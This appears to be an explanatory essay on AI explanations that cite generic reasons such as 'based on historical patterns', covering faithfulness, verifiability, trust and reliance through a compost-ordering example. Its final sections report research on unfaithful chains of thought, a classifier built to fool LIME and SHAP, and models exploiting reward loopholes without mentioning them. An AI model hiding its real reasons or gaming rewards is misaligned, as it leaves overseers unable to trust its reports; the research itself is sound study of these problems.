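# AI explanations that cite patterns without showing the data

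## Answers, stated reasons and evidence

AI systems that advise people often give a reason with the answer. The reason may be a list of factors, an argument or a link to a document. Sometimes it is only a stock phrase, such as "based on historical patterns" or "based on similar cases", without the records that would show the pattern. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning outputs understandable to people, disagree about how these reasons affect readers, partly because "explanation" and "trust" each have several meanings.

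Suppose a manager at a garden-supply wholesaler uses a stock-ordering assistant, and in February it displays one line about a brand of potting compost: "Order 400 units for March, based on historical patterns." The line gives her a number and suggests that it has something to do with the past. She does not know whether the patterns come from this warehouse or all of them, or from last March or the last ten. She also cannot tell whether the records support 400 or whether the system had almost no records and used a default. If the same phrase would have appeared beside 40 or 4,000, it is no evidence for 400 in particular. A short probability calculation can make this last point exact.

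The line on her screen contains an answer ("order 400 units") and a rationale, which is the reason the system states for its answer, whether or not that reason actually produced it. This rationale is generic because it would fit almost any answer the assistant could give. The line contains no evidence, meaning records, passages, counts or cases that bear on whether 400 is right. It also leaves out the rule for getting from such evidence to the number.

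The philosopher Stephen Toulmin named these parts in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), which *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) summarises. Suppose someone makes the claim that Harry is a British subject. If a challenger asks "What have you got to go on?", the speaker supplies data, in this case that Harry was born in Bermuda. If the challenger then asks how that leads to the claim, the speaker gives a warrant, the rule that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects.

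"Based on historical patterns" contains no data, such as a sales figure or a date, although it looks like a reply to the request for data. It names a kind of warrant, roughly that future demand will generally resemble past demand. Answering the question about Harry with "nationality law" would likewise name a kind of warrant without giving any data.

Even as a warrant, the cited pattern is vague. Hitchcock (2002) points out in *Toulmin's Warrants* that a single argument can usually rest on any of several general rules, and that what matters is whether one of them is well established. In the compost case, the rule might be that this March will resemble last March, that March sales run a fixed percentage above February's, or that warehouses of a given size sell alike. Each could yield a different order from the same records. Toulmin also asked what backs a warrant, and some of his examples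 rest on statistics. A forecasting rule needs that kind of backing, in the form of a count of how often it has held. He also allowed for rebuttals, which are circumstances in which the rule should not apply, such as a half-price sale last March. The manager may remember the sale, but she can't use that knowledge because she doesn't know whether last March's sales were used to calculate the number.

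### Faithful, plausible and verifiable

A longer rationale would not necessarily serve the reader better. A rationale can be judged on three separate qualities, two of which have standard definitions from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). It is plausible if it sounds convincing to the people who read it, and faithful if it correctly describes how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that many researchers conflate the two, which could do real harm. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case.

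Reading a rationale closely will not reveal whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. Researchers therefore use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because these tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since it simplifies what it describes, and prefer to ask how faithful it is.

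The third property, verifiability, concerns the answer more than the system. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, define verification as determining whether a proposed answer is correct. A rationale is verifiable if it lets its reader do that with a manageable amount of effort. Their clearest example is a maze. If an AI says only that there is a way through, a person has to solve the maze or take the answer on faith, but a line drawn from entrance to exit lets her confirm it in seconds.

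Each property can occur without the other two. If the assistant simply repeats last year's order and a text generator adds that "gardeners replant early after a mild winter", the explanation is only plausible. If the assistant instead prints the several thousand numerical weights of its forecasting model, the printout is faithful, but it will persuade nobody, and the manager cannot use it to check the order. The assistant might also display "see order book, lines 212 to 219", a reference that a separate program looked up after the forecast was finished. This is a poor description of how the forecast came about, and on its face it is hardly persuasive. But if those eight lines are firm customer orders for March totalling 400, and the wholesaler sells this compost only to order, the manager can verify the figure by adding them up.

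Fok and Weld conclude that verifiability matters more than faithfulness for a single decision. That seems right for the manager in February, but less obviously so for whoever decides whether to keep the assistant for another year. Fok and Weld acknowledge that faithful explanations may help people learn what a system can and cannot do. An explanation that helps users is not necessarily faithful, however. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with the highlights than without them, even though the highlights would misdescribe the model every time.

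The manager cannot use the phrase "based on historical patterns" to check anything. This criticism is more reliable than calling the phrase false, which will often be wrong. The phrase is mildly plausible, and it may even be faithful in a limited sense, since a model fitted to past sales does work from patterns in those sales.

### Trust and reliance

*To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) identifies Lee and See's definition of trust, from *Trust in automation* (2004), as the most widely used in research on AI. Under this definition, trust is an attitude. A person trusts a system when she expects it to help her reach her goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and she could lose something. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person then does with the system's answer, and researchers measure it by how often people accept the system's recommendations.

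Trust and reliance often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. A compost manager might distrust an AI assistant but accept its order anyway because she has three hundred other lines to approve before lunch. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants who trusted the AI more followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.425), and trust accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI. Participants who trusted the AI less used the underlying evidence more. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

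Overreliance means accepting a system's answer when it is wrong. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. Underreliance means rejecting an answer that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

Reliance on AI advice is hard to measure. If the manager had already pencilled in 400 before she looked at the screen, her agreement doesn't show that she relied on the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments. Ten only compare the final decision with the right answer. Another ten use a stricter count that excludes cases where the person and the AI were both right or both wrong from the start, leaving only those where they disagreed. Most of the experiments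 make the stricter count possible by asking participants to decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards. People can rate a system highly even when they follow its wrong advice, and Raees and Papangelis warn that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether reliance was appropriate.

Fok and Weld have a more basic objection, that the usual definition makes appropriate reliance a matter of luck. Two loan applications are identical and the AI gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the usual definition, following the advice was appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second, though nobody could have told the cases apart. They would call reliance appropriate when the person defers to whichever party is more likely to be right, judged beforehand. Experimenters can still grade by outcome, because they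 know the correct answers and can average over many decisions. The forward-looking definition is more useful to the manager, who needs some indication of whether the assistant's answer is likely to be better than her own guess on this order.

A good track record gives her part of that. But if she defers every time because the assistant is better on average, she can only match it. To reach complementary performance, where person and AI together do better than either alone, she has to recognise which orders the assistant gets wrong. A rationale could help her do this, provided it contains something about the particular order.

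### Producing trust and justifying it

People who object to generic rationales sometimes say that such reasons fail to support trust. This can mean that the reasons don't reassure readers or that they give readers no grounds to be reassured, and either claim can be true while the other is false. Only experiments can settle the first claim, while the second depends on what the rationale contains and how it is connected to the system's performance.

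In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust. A system is trustworthy for some purpose if it can do what people count on it to do, and trust is warranted only if that capability causes it. In their example, developers with large budgets tend to build both better models and more attractive interfaces, so a user who trusts a system because of its interface will often be right. Her trust is still unwarranted, because it would not change if someone ruined the model but left the interface alone. They suggest a type of experiment in which researchers measure trust, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. The change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

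The stock-ordering assistant does badly on this test. If its forecasts were replaced with random numbers between 300 and 500, the line would still read "based on historical patterns", and the manager would have the same confidence in them from reading it. By this standard her confidence was unwarranted even if the forecasts were excellent, although in that case she would not have found out. The assistant would do better if it displayed the phrase only when it had enough sales history, for example five years, and otherwise displayed "too little history for a forecast". The phrase would then no longer be generic, because its appearance would depend on something that matters, the amount of data available.

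According to Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, warranted trust can come from a system's reasoning or from its record. A patient may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies, because the patient thinks medical reasoning should work that way, or a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. An assistant that cites "historical patterns" alludes to something like the studies without naming any, and it doesn't provide a record of correct answers. The manager could still have good grounds for trust if, for instance, she had compared the assistant's orders with what she sold for two years, but the rationale would have contributed nothing to those grounds. Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that explaining itself does not make a system trustworthy, and that people can be justified in using a system that offers no explanation.

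*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that a user can reasonably refuse to defer to an AI when its training data are opaque or its track record is poor, and rejects the idea that such a user must dislike new technology. So a manager who ignores the assistant until someone shows her its past errors is behaving sensibly, although a product team might record her as failing to adopt the product.

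A stated reason is worrying when it raises people's trust in an answer without giving grounds for that trust. This could realistically happen, since *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

### Four kinds of system

The compost line could have come from very different kinds of system, and the manager could not tell which by looking at it. In the simplest, a predictive model produces the number, and the program attaches a sentence that a developer wrote in advance. In another, a separate method such as LIME or SHAP estimates afterwards how much each input contributed to the model's output, and software can then put the estimates into words. A language model writes its own reasons, but Sarkar (2024) stresses in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*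 that these are just more generated text, produced without inspecting how the model arrived at its answer. Finally, some systems retrieve documents and cite them, which Sarkar does count as true explanation because the reader can follow the reference to a source outside the model.

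## What a generic reason leaves out and what checking requires

The manager needs much the same details to judge the compost line, whichever kind of system printed it. These include which warehouses the records cover and whether "historical" refers to sales or to the orders the wholesaler placed with the manufacturer. Even the right sales records can understate demand. If the warehouse ran out of compost on 20 March two years ago, that month's sales were limited by its stock, and customers may have wanted more.

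The period, the number of cases and any exceptions matter just as much. Suppose the warehouse sold 280, 340 and 580 units in the last three Marches. The average is 400, which would account for the order, but the average of the last two is 460, and last March's figure is 580. Three Marches is also a very small sample, and none of them came within 50 units of the average. Last March included the half-price sale, and without that month the average falls to 310. An order of 310, 400, 460 or 580 could therefore be described as "based on historical patterns".

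A more specific pattern can still lack a base rate, meaning how often the result occurs anyway. Suppose the explanation read "sales rose in March after eight of the last ten mild winters". If sales rise in eight Marches out of ten whatever the winter was like, the mild weather is not evidence for a large order.

The manager would also need to know why the system counted these cases as similar to hers. Any method that retrieves similar cases needs some measure of similarity. Matching by month includes the half-price sale, while matching by month and price excludes it. Finally, last year's records would not show whether conditions have since changed, for example because a rival garden centre opened in November or the manufacturer shrank the bag.

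People do ask for some of this information. *EUCA* (2021) studied what non-technical users want from AI explanations. Some participants named the size of the training dataset as a reason for trust, and one compared a large database to long experience. But size alone is a poor guide, because ten million sales records may include only three Marches of sales for this compost. A short note such as "280, 340 and 580 sold in the last three Marches; the last was half-price" would cover most of the gaps, so the manager doesn't need a page of documentation beside each of three hundred lines.

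### Why a sentence on every answer carries no information

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows exactly what the generic phrase is worth. Call an order right if it comes within 50 units of what the warehouse goes on to sell, and suppose that 70% of the assistant's orders are right. Before reading the rationale, the manager should give this order a probability of 0.70. After reading it, she should give it

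P(right | phrase) = P(phrase | right) × 0.70 / [P(phrase | right) × 0.70 + P(phrase | wrong) × 0.30]

The phrase appears on every line, so its probability is 1 whether the order is right or wrong, and the formula gives 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30), which is still 0.70. If the phrase appeared on a random half of the lines, both probabilities would be 0.5 and would also cancel. Reading the phrase raises the probability that an order is right only if it appears more often with right orders than with wrong ones. For example, if an assistant printed it only when it had plenty of sales history, it might appear on 80% of right orders and 60% of wrong ones. Reading it would then raise the probability from 0.70 to about 0.76.

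Now suppose the manager opens the sales records and checks whether the order is close to sales in earlier Marches without a promotion. Say that 90% of right orders pass this check and 30% of wrong ones do. In a thousand orders, the results would be:

| | Right | Wrong | Probability of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 700 | 300 | 0.70 |
| Orders that pass | 630 | 90 | 0.875 |
| Orders that fail | 70 | 210 | 0.25 |

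An order of 400 would probably fail when compared with 280 and 340, the figures for two Marches without promotions. The check distinguishes between orders that looked identical on the screen, but it doesn't prove an order right or wrong, since 90 wrong orders pass and 70 right ones fail.

The check's practical value depends on what she can do when an order fails it. Suppose she gets 60% of orders right when she works them out herself, and that this rate also holds for orders that fail the check. Alone, she does worse than the assistant, which gets 70% right. If she accepts the 720 orders that pass and works out the other 280 by hand, she gets 630 + 168 = 798 right in a thousand. This is complementary performance, because the result is better than either achieves alone, and it comes entirely from the check. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define the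 value of information as the improvement in expected results when an ideal decision-maker can act on it. Here the value is 0.798 − 0.70 = 0.098, or 98 more right orders per thousand. The generic phrase has a value of zero because it would not change any sensible decision.

Guo and colleagues also prove that if software computes an explanation only from a model's inputs and prediction, an ideal reasoner who already has both gains nothing from it, because processing information cannot add to it. But people are not ideal reasoners. A doctor may have the whole X-ray in front of her and still miss what matters in it, and an explanation can help her find it. The manager has a simpler problem. She has never seen the inputs, so three sales figures would be new to her even though they were already in the database.

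Some explanations also carry more information than others. Guo and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation for a medical decision, using hospital records and chest X-rays. Similar past cases, taken alone, contained more information about the patient's condition than the lists of influential features from LIME and SHAP. All four contained much less information than the full record.

### Explanations that let people check

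Fok and Weld propose that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's recommendation. In their maze example, a person who can see the AI's route needs to put in her own effort only where that route runs through a wall. She and the AI can then do better together than either would alone, even if the AI makes more mistakes than she does.

In one extreme example, Avery labels 80% of images correctly, Blake labels 50%, and the AI labels only 10%, but its explanations always reveal whether it is right. If both people accept the AI's right answers and label the remaining images themselves, Avery reaches 82% and Blake 55%. The AI helps them despite its low accuracy because its errors are so easy to reject.

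Fok and Weld compare the highlighted route to a certificate in computational complexity theory. For NP-complete problems, finding a solution probably takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, but checking a proposed solution (the certificate) is quick. One such problem asks whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring may take an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each link once. Mazes are not NP-complete and computers solve them easily, so the comparison concerns only the gap between finding and checking. A failed check rules out only the proposed solution, so a route that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze has no exit.

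Most explanations allow only partial verification. Fok and Weld argue that a line covering 90% of the route through a maze would probably still save enough effort to help. If the question is which of three exits has the shortest path from the start, they expect that a valid path to the recommended exit would not help, because another exit may be closer. They conjecture that showing the shortest path to each exit would help. The reader could then compare the three paths, but would still have to trust that each was the shortest available. The stock order resembles this harder maze because the manager wants to know whether 400 is better than 300 or 500, so she needs information about those alternatives too.

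Explanations in the same format can differ in whether they let a reader check the AI's answer. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, highlighting "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopaedia is enough. If the question is whether a film review is favourable, highlighting a sentence that praises the special effects helps very little, because the review may go on to call the film terrible. Highlights can sometimes expose a serious error, as when a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think such cases are rare, because AI systems often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible. Even when the reason is plainly bad, the answer may still be right, so the person has to solve the problem from scratch.

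The person also needs enough knowledge to recognise a right answer. Fok and Weld draw on older psychological research into groups. To solve a mathematical puzzle, a group needs only one member who has the solution and can demonstrate it to the rest. Deciding whether to approve a loan is more a matter of judgement, and there may be nothing to demonstrate.

To support the theory, Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier experiments. They classify five of the explanations as enabling verification, and all five led to complementary performance. 21 of the other 24 did not. The remaining three are ambiguous because people also reached complementary performance when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score.

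The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the studies themselves, and they used a yes or no even though they describe verifiability as a spectrum. For two results on multiple-choice questions about long texts, Fok and Weld class a fixed written rationale as not enabling verification and an interactive one as enabling it. That is reasonable, but knowing the results could influence such a judgment. The tasks also differ, with the five successes coming from mazes, trivia and other question answering, and many of the failures from predicting reoffending, income or prices. Perhaps people and AI work better together on questions with findable answers. The table fits the theory well, but it cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the task.

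In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments and found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. We would expect this result if most explanations don't help people check the AI's answers, but the review did not sort explanations by whether they could be checked. Their newer review, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI and does link explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but it doesn't establish why. When the AI is better at a task than the person, people do better by accepting more of its answers, so an explanation could produce this gain by being persuasive. On average, the combinations still did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the link with explanations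 is exploratory and does not show cause.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether reading a language model's justification helps a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The measure gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a reader who accepts everything scores no better than chance. In a small study, 19 undergraduates correctly judged answers to competition-style maths problems 83.6% of the time without the justification and 80.9% with it.

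For larger comparisons, Zhu and colleagues used language models as readers, after finding that the models' judgements agreed moderately with the students'. More accurate models did not write more useful justifications, and often wrote less useful ones. Training one small model on answers that people prefer made its errors harder to spot. Before the training, readers caught 72% of the wrong answers in school arithmetic that had looked right without a justification; after it, they caught 60%. Rewording the justifications or adding expressions of confidence did not help. New information did, whether it came from comparing several attempts at the same problem or from an outside fact-check. A developer who expands "based on historical patterns" into a fluent paragraph without adding any figures should therefore not expect the manager to catch more bad orders.

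### The cost of checking

The manager may not check even when she can. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a right answer, perhaps without being aware of it. On this account, overreliance is often a choice, and it should fall when checking takes less effort or mistakes have worse consequences.

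In five studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in a pilot. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route always passed through a wall.

In small mazes, the highlighted route made no difference to overreliance, presumably because solving the maze took little more effort than tracing the route. It made no clear difference in medium mazes either, contrary to what the researchers predicted. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 grids), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers.

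The presentation mattered too. Participants who read the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") accepted more wrong answers than people who saw it drawn on the maze, and did no better than people who saw no route. The list contained everything they needed to check the answer, but using it was tedious. When the researchers turned the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version.

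As expected, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn 50 cents for each correct maze than when they could earn one cent. In a final study, participants could work without the explanation for a fixed reward or with it for a smaller one. They gave up more of the reward to have the explanation when the maze was harder, and when the route was drawn rather than written.

This helps to explain why many earlier experiments found no benefit. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that reading an AI's argument about a comprehension question can take as much effort as reading the passage, in which case a person may as well do the task herself or accept the answer. Their own explanations were unusually good because checking them always separated right answers from wrong ones, whereas the manager's sales check passes 30% of wrong orders. The stakes were also low, and some participants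 enjoyed the mazes more than a manager is likely to enjoy stock control.

Suppose the manager needs two minutes to look up the records for an order and ten to work one out by hand. Checking a thousand orders and redoing the 280 that fail would take 4,800 minutes and produce 98 more correct orders than accepting everything, or one for every 49 minutes of work. If the records were in another system and each check took eight minutes, each extra correct order would take 110 minutes, and the whole process would take longer than doing every order by hand. She might then reasonably accept the assistant's figures for cheap items and check only the expensive ones. Printing the March sales beside the order would help her more than urging her to be vigilant.

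People describe their everyday habits in similar terms. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) was more likely to verify an answer when a mistake would matter more, when they didn't know enough to judge it, or when it seemed illogical. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found that 67% said they double-checked information before acting on it. Whether they checked had no detectable link with their trust in the chatbot. They most often checked facts and numbers. The respondents were mostly students describing their own behaviour, and the survey used only one question each for trust and checking, so there could still be a weak link. The result is also hard to reconcile with the fact-checking experiment, in which people who trusted the AI less used the evidence more. Still, the survey suggests that there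 are ways to get people to check without making them more suspicious, and that these may work better.

### Debugging, forecasts and track records

Fok and Weld, whose theory covers only individual decisions, accept that explanations of a model's process can help people who debug or audit it. So do Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, although they want researchers to stop relying on after-the-fact explanations to win users' trust. A developer who learns that the forecasting model relies heavily on data from last March may then discover that it treats a half-price sale as ordinary demand. To make this possible, the rationale has to be faithful to the model and name the inputs and their influence. A rationale that cites only "historical patterns" is as useless to the developer as it is to the manager. The system would also need to keep a record of the data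 and the model version behind each order.

Forecasts are a more serious problem for the theory, because nobody can verify in February how much compost will sell in March. Fok and Weld recognise that chance limits what any explanation can do in such tasks. But the manager can still check what went into the forecast, and the calculation above shows that a check can be worth making even if it doesn't settle the answer. The system could also give her a range and a probability, such as a 70% chance that sales will fall between 350 and 450. Over many orders, someone can then test its calibration by checking whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

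Stated confidence helps a manager decide which orders to question only if it is higher for some orders than for others and the higher figures go with better results. Calibration alone doesn't ensure this. An assistant that is right on 70% of its orders and prints "70% confident" beside every one is perfectly calibrated, but once the manager knows the average, the figure is no more useful to her than the generic phrase.

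People constantly rely on things they cannot explain. Few patients could say how a digital thermometer works, but they are right to believe its reading. Some philosophers apply this idea to computers and call it computational reliabilism. *Grounds for trust* (2019) argues that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the process yields trustworthy results most of the time. *Beyond transparency* (2025) applies the same test to algorithms. It holds that the justification comes from indicators of reliability outside the algorithm, such as performance measures and expert competence, so nobody has to reveal its internal workings.

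This is a good argument against demanding an explanation for everything, but it doesn't justify the generic phrase. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how laypeople should decide which of several rival experts to believe. *A Paradigm for Your Thoughts* lists the kinds of evidence he recommends: track record, the experts' arguments, agreement among experts, independent evidence of expertise, and signs of bias. The essay objects that these tests fail in fields without settled standards, where it may take an expert to judge who has been right. Stock ordering is easier to judge, because anyone can compare the order with what sold.

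Developers who want users to trust a system on this basis should therefore publish its results. Most participants in *EUCA* wanted to know a system's accuracy on past test data, and one preferred trying it out to watching a demonstration. Afroogh and colleagues propose that qualified experts test systems and certify their performance, so that each user doesn't have to. An overall accuracy figure would help the manager, but results for seasonal goods, or for the months after a promotion, would be more useful. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can fail on snow. Experienced photographers know this and override it there. They could not have learned when to do so from an average over all photographs, which would also go out of date if the manufacturer changed the software.

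A developer might reply that "historical patterns" is an honest reason. Some forecasting models combine hundreds of weak signals, none of which explains much, and any short list of reasons would misrepresent them. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) gives this reply some theoretical support. It models explanation as a search through the explainer's concepts for one that the listener shares and that connects to the thing to be explained. In the simplest version, an explainer with 1,000 concepts needs 100 steps on average to find one if the listener shares 9 of them, and 10 steps if the listener shares 99. Each step takes time or effort, so even honest, cooperative parties may rationally give up before they succeed, and the listener then has to trust the explainer or do without. But the paper also warns that a language model can fill the gap with a spurious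 explanation, and that people who accept one may ask for fewer real explanations later.

The developer may be right that the model is too diffuse to summarise, but can still easily state the dates of its sales data, how many Marches they include and how accurate its past orders were. The developer can also rerun the forecast without last March and show how much the order changes. If even that reveals nothing useful, the screen could read: "No single factor explains this order. Past orders for this brand came within 50 units of sales in 17 of the last 24 months." That would give the manager good grounds for a probability of about 0.70 that this order will also come within 50 units. To judge this particular order more accurately, she would still have to look at the sales data.

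## Where stated reasons come from and whether they are true

How the program produces its reasons partly determines whether a developer can print anything better than "based on historical patterns". Stored sentences, LIME or SHAP scores, and reasons written by a language model can all fail to match the real cause of the order, though the mismatch arises at different points.

### Sentences written in advance

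In the simplest version of the stock-ordering assistant, a display program receives the number 400 from the forecasting model and prints a stored sentence beside it. If the display program receives only the number, the sentence cannot reflect how the model calculated it, and will stay the same when the developer changes the model.

Less crude templates have a blank for the program to fill, as in "mainly because of ___". Their accuracy depends on the rule that fills the blank and on whether anything changes the number after the forecast. Suppose the model forecasts 520 units, but a separate rule caps orders for bulky goods at 400 because no more will fit on the shelves. The manager would read that the order was based on historical patterns, although shelf space had determined the number.

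Researchers have studied this kind of sentence on Facebook, where users can click "Why am I seeing this?" beside an ad. Users cannot normally check the answer, because only Facebook and the advertiser know whom the advertiser targeted. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) recruited volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded each ad they saw and its explanation. To check the explanations, the researchers bought ads aimed at these volunteers and compared what Facebook told them with the targeting the researchers had chosen.

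The explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Apart from age, gender and location, they named at most one of the attributes the researchers had used. Where several attributes of the same kind applied, Facebook showed the one shared by the most people, which is usually the least informative. If an advertiser targeted smartphone owners who are worried about debt, an explanation that mentioned only the smartphone would be true but nearly useless. Andreou and colleagues pointed out that a dishonest advertiser could exploit this by adding a very common attribute to hide a sensitive one.

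The explanations also said that there might be other reasons, and this part could be wrong too. Quartz reported that this part cited a location even when the researchers had not specified one. Facebook replied that it reviews every ad before publication to catch malicious advertisers. That may stop some abuse, but it doesn't help a user who is shown only one of the five attributes behind a legitimate ad.

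Later audits suggest that the problem has persisted since the 2018 version of the feature. Burgess, Carah and colleagues (2024), in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, used their own walkthroughs of Facebook and Instagram and data from the Australian Ad Observatory. They found that the explanations did not always match how Meta, Facebook's parent company, sells its advertising tools and how advertisers use them. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why Am I Still Seeing This*, found that most explanations for local ads did not mention location targeting, although location was probably relevant. The earlier explanations could instead name a location that nobody had chosen. Castleman and Korolova also found that the explanations did not tell people who had asked to "See less" of a topic why they still saw ads on it.

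Castleman and Korolova suspect that the cause is a shift to targeting by AI. When an advertiser selects "gardening", a template can copy that label into the explanation, but there may be no label to copy if a model chooses the audience. The explanation could then report the advertiser's settings accurately and still omit why this particular person saw the ad.

Other companies besides Meta have this problem. *A Year Under the DSA* (2026) examined 48,511 of these notices from Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X. Their precision varied widely, and they often left out key targeting information. Advertising is a hard case because a full explanation might reveal an advertiser's strategy or something a user finds intrusive. The developer of a stock-ordering assistant has less reason to hide information. But most of the faults found in these audits are omissions, and a stored sentence can leave things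 out even when nobody intends to hide them.

### Feature scores put into words

LIME and SHAP at least compute their explanations from the model's outputs. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula that roughly reproduces the model's outputs for cases close to the original. SHAP divides the difference between the model's output and a baseline among the inputs, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings. Each input's share is the change in output when that input is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the inputs.

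Suppose the assistant's model has only two inputs, last March's sales and a mild winter, and a baseline order of 300. Last March's sales alone would raise the order to 380, the mild winter alone would leave it at 300, and the two together would raise it to 400. Last March's sales add 80 if they are counted first and 100 if they are counted second, so their score is the average, 90. The mild winter adds nothing if it is counted first and 20 if it is counted second, so its score is 10. The scores add up to 100, the difference between the baseline and the final order. Software could turn them into "mainly because of high sales last March". This is far more useful than the generic phrase, because the manager can remember the half-price sale and question the order.

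Sarkar counts LIME and SHAP as genuine explanations of a model because they have a concrete connection to the model's behaviour. But that connection can fail in several ways. The score of 90 measures a contribution to the difference between the order of 400 and a baseline of 300. A developer who chose another baseline would get other scores, and the printed sentence doesn't mention a baseline. The sentence also leaves out the sizes of the scores, so "Because of last March's sales and the mild winter" would describe 50 and 50 as fairly as 90 and 10. Researchers have formulas for scoring the faithfulness of such lists, but a good result for the numbers doesn't guarantee that the sentence is faithful.

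If the model forecast 520 and a later rule cut the order to 400 to fit the shelf limit, SHAP would explain the 520. Even an excellent explanation of the model might therefore explain the order poorly.

A subtler difficulty is that both methods measure how much each input matters by running the model on altered copies, whose combinations of inputs may never occur, such as last March's sales without last March's discount. The model's output for such a case is weak evidence of how it treats real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a classifier that discriminated by race when it received real people's records, but switched to a harmless feature when the input looked artificial. LIME and SHAP mostly fed it artificial inputs, so their explanations could hide the discrimination. Few developers would go to this trouble, but a model built without any intent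 to deceive can also behave differently on artificial cases, and nobody reading the printed sentence would know.

### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model that has just answered a question can always produce a reason for the answer. Sarkar stresses that this reason is only more generated text. He recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was and that it could be found in legal databases such as Westlaw. This reply came from the same source as the invented cases, so it could not verify them.

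Many models, however, now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because a model takes its own earlier words as input when it produces the next ones, this text can help cause the answer. It might therefore be faithful in a way that an explanation written after the answer could not be, though it may not include everything that influenced the answer.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether models' stated reasons are true. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples. In one version, they rearranged the options in the examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) even when it was wrong, and wrote arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. In another version, the user suggested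 an answer. Accuracy across 13 tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

Those models are long out of date, and nobody had trained them to reason at length. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran a similar test on two models trained to do so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked each question twice, once plainly and once with a hint that pointed to one of the options. They used six kinds of hint, including one in which the user claimed that a Stanford professor favoured the answer and another in which the prompt gave the answer and stated that it came from unauthorised access to a system. The researchers kept the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one, and checked whether the chain of thought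 mentioned the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For the hint about unauthorised access, the figures were 41% and 19%. Claude's unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than its faithful ones, so lack of space does not explain the missing mentions. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Further training that rewarded right answers raised Claude's rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on a general-knowledge test and 20% on graduate-level science questions.

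In another experiment, the researchers trained models in environments where a loophole rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six environments, the loophole came up in fewer than 2% of their chains of thought.

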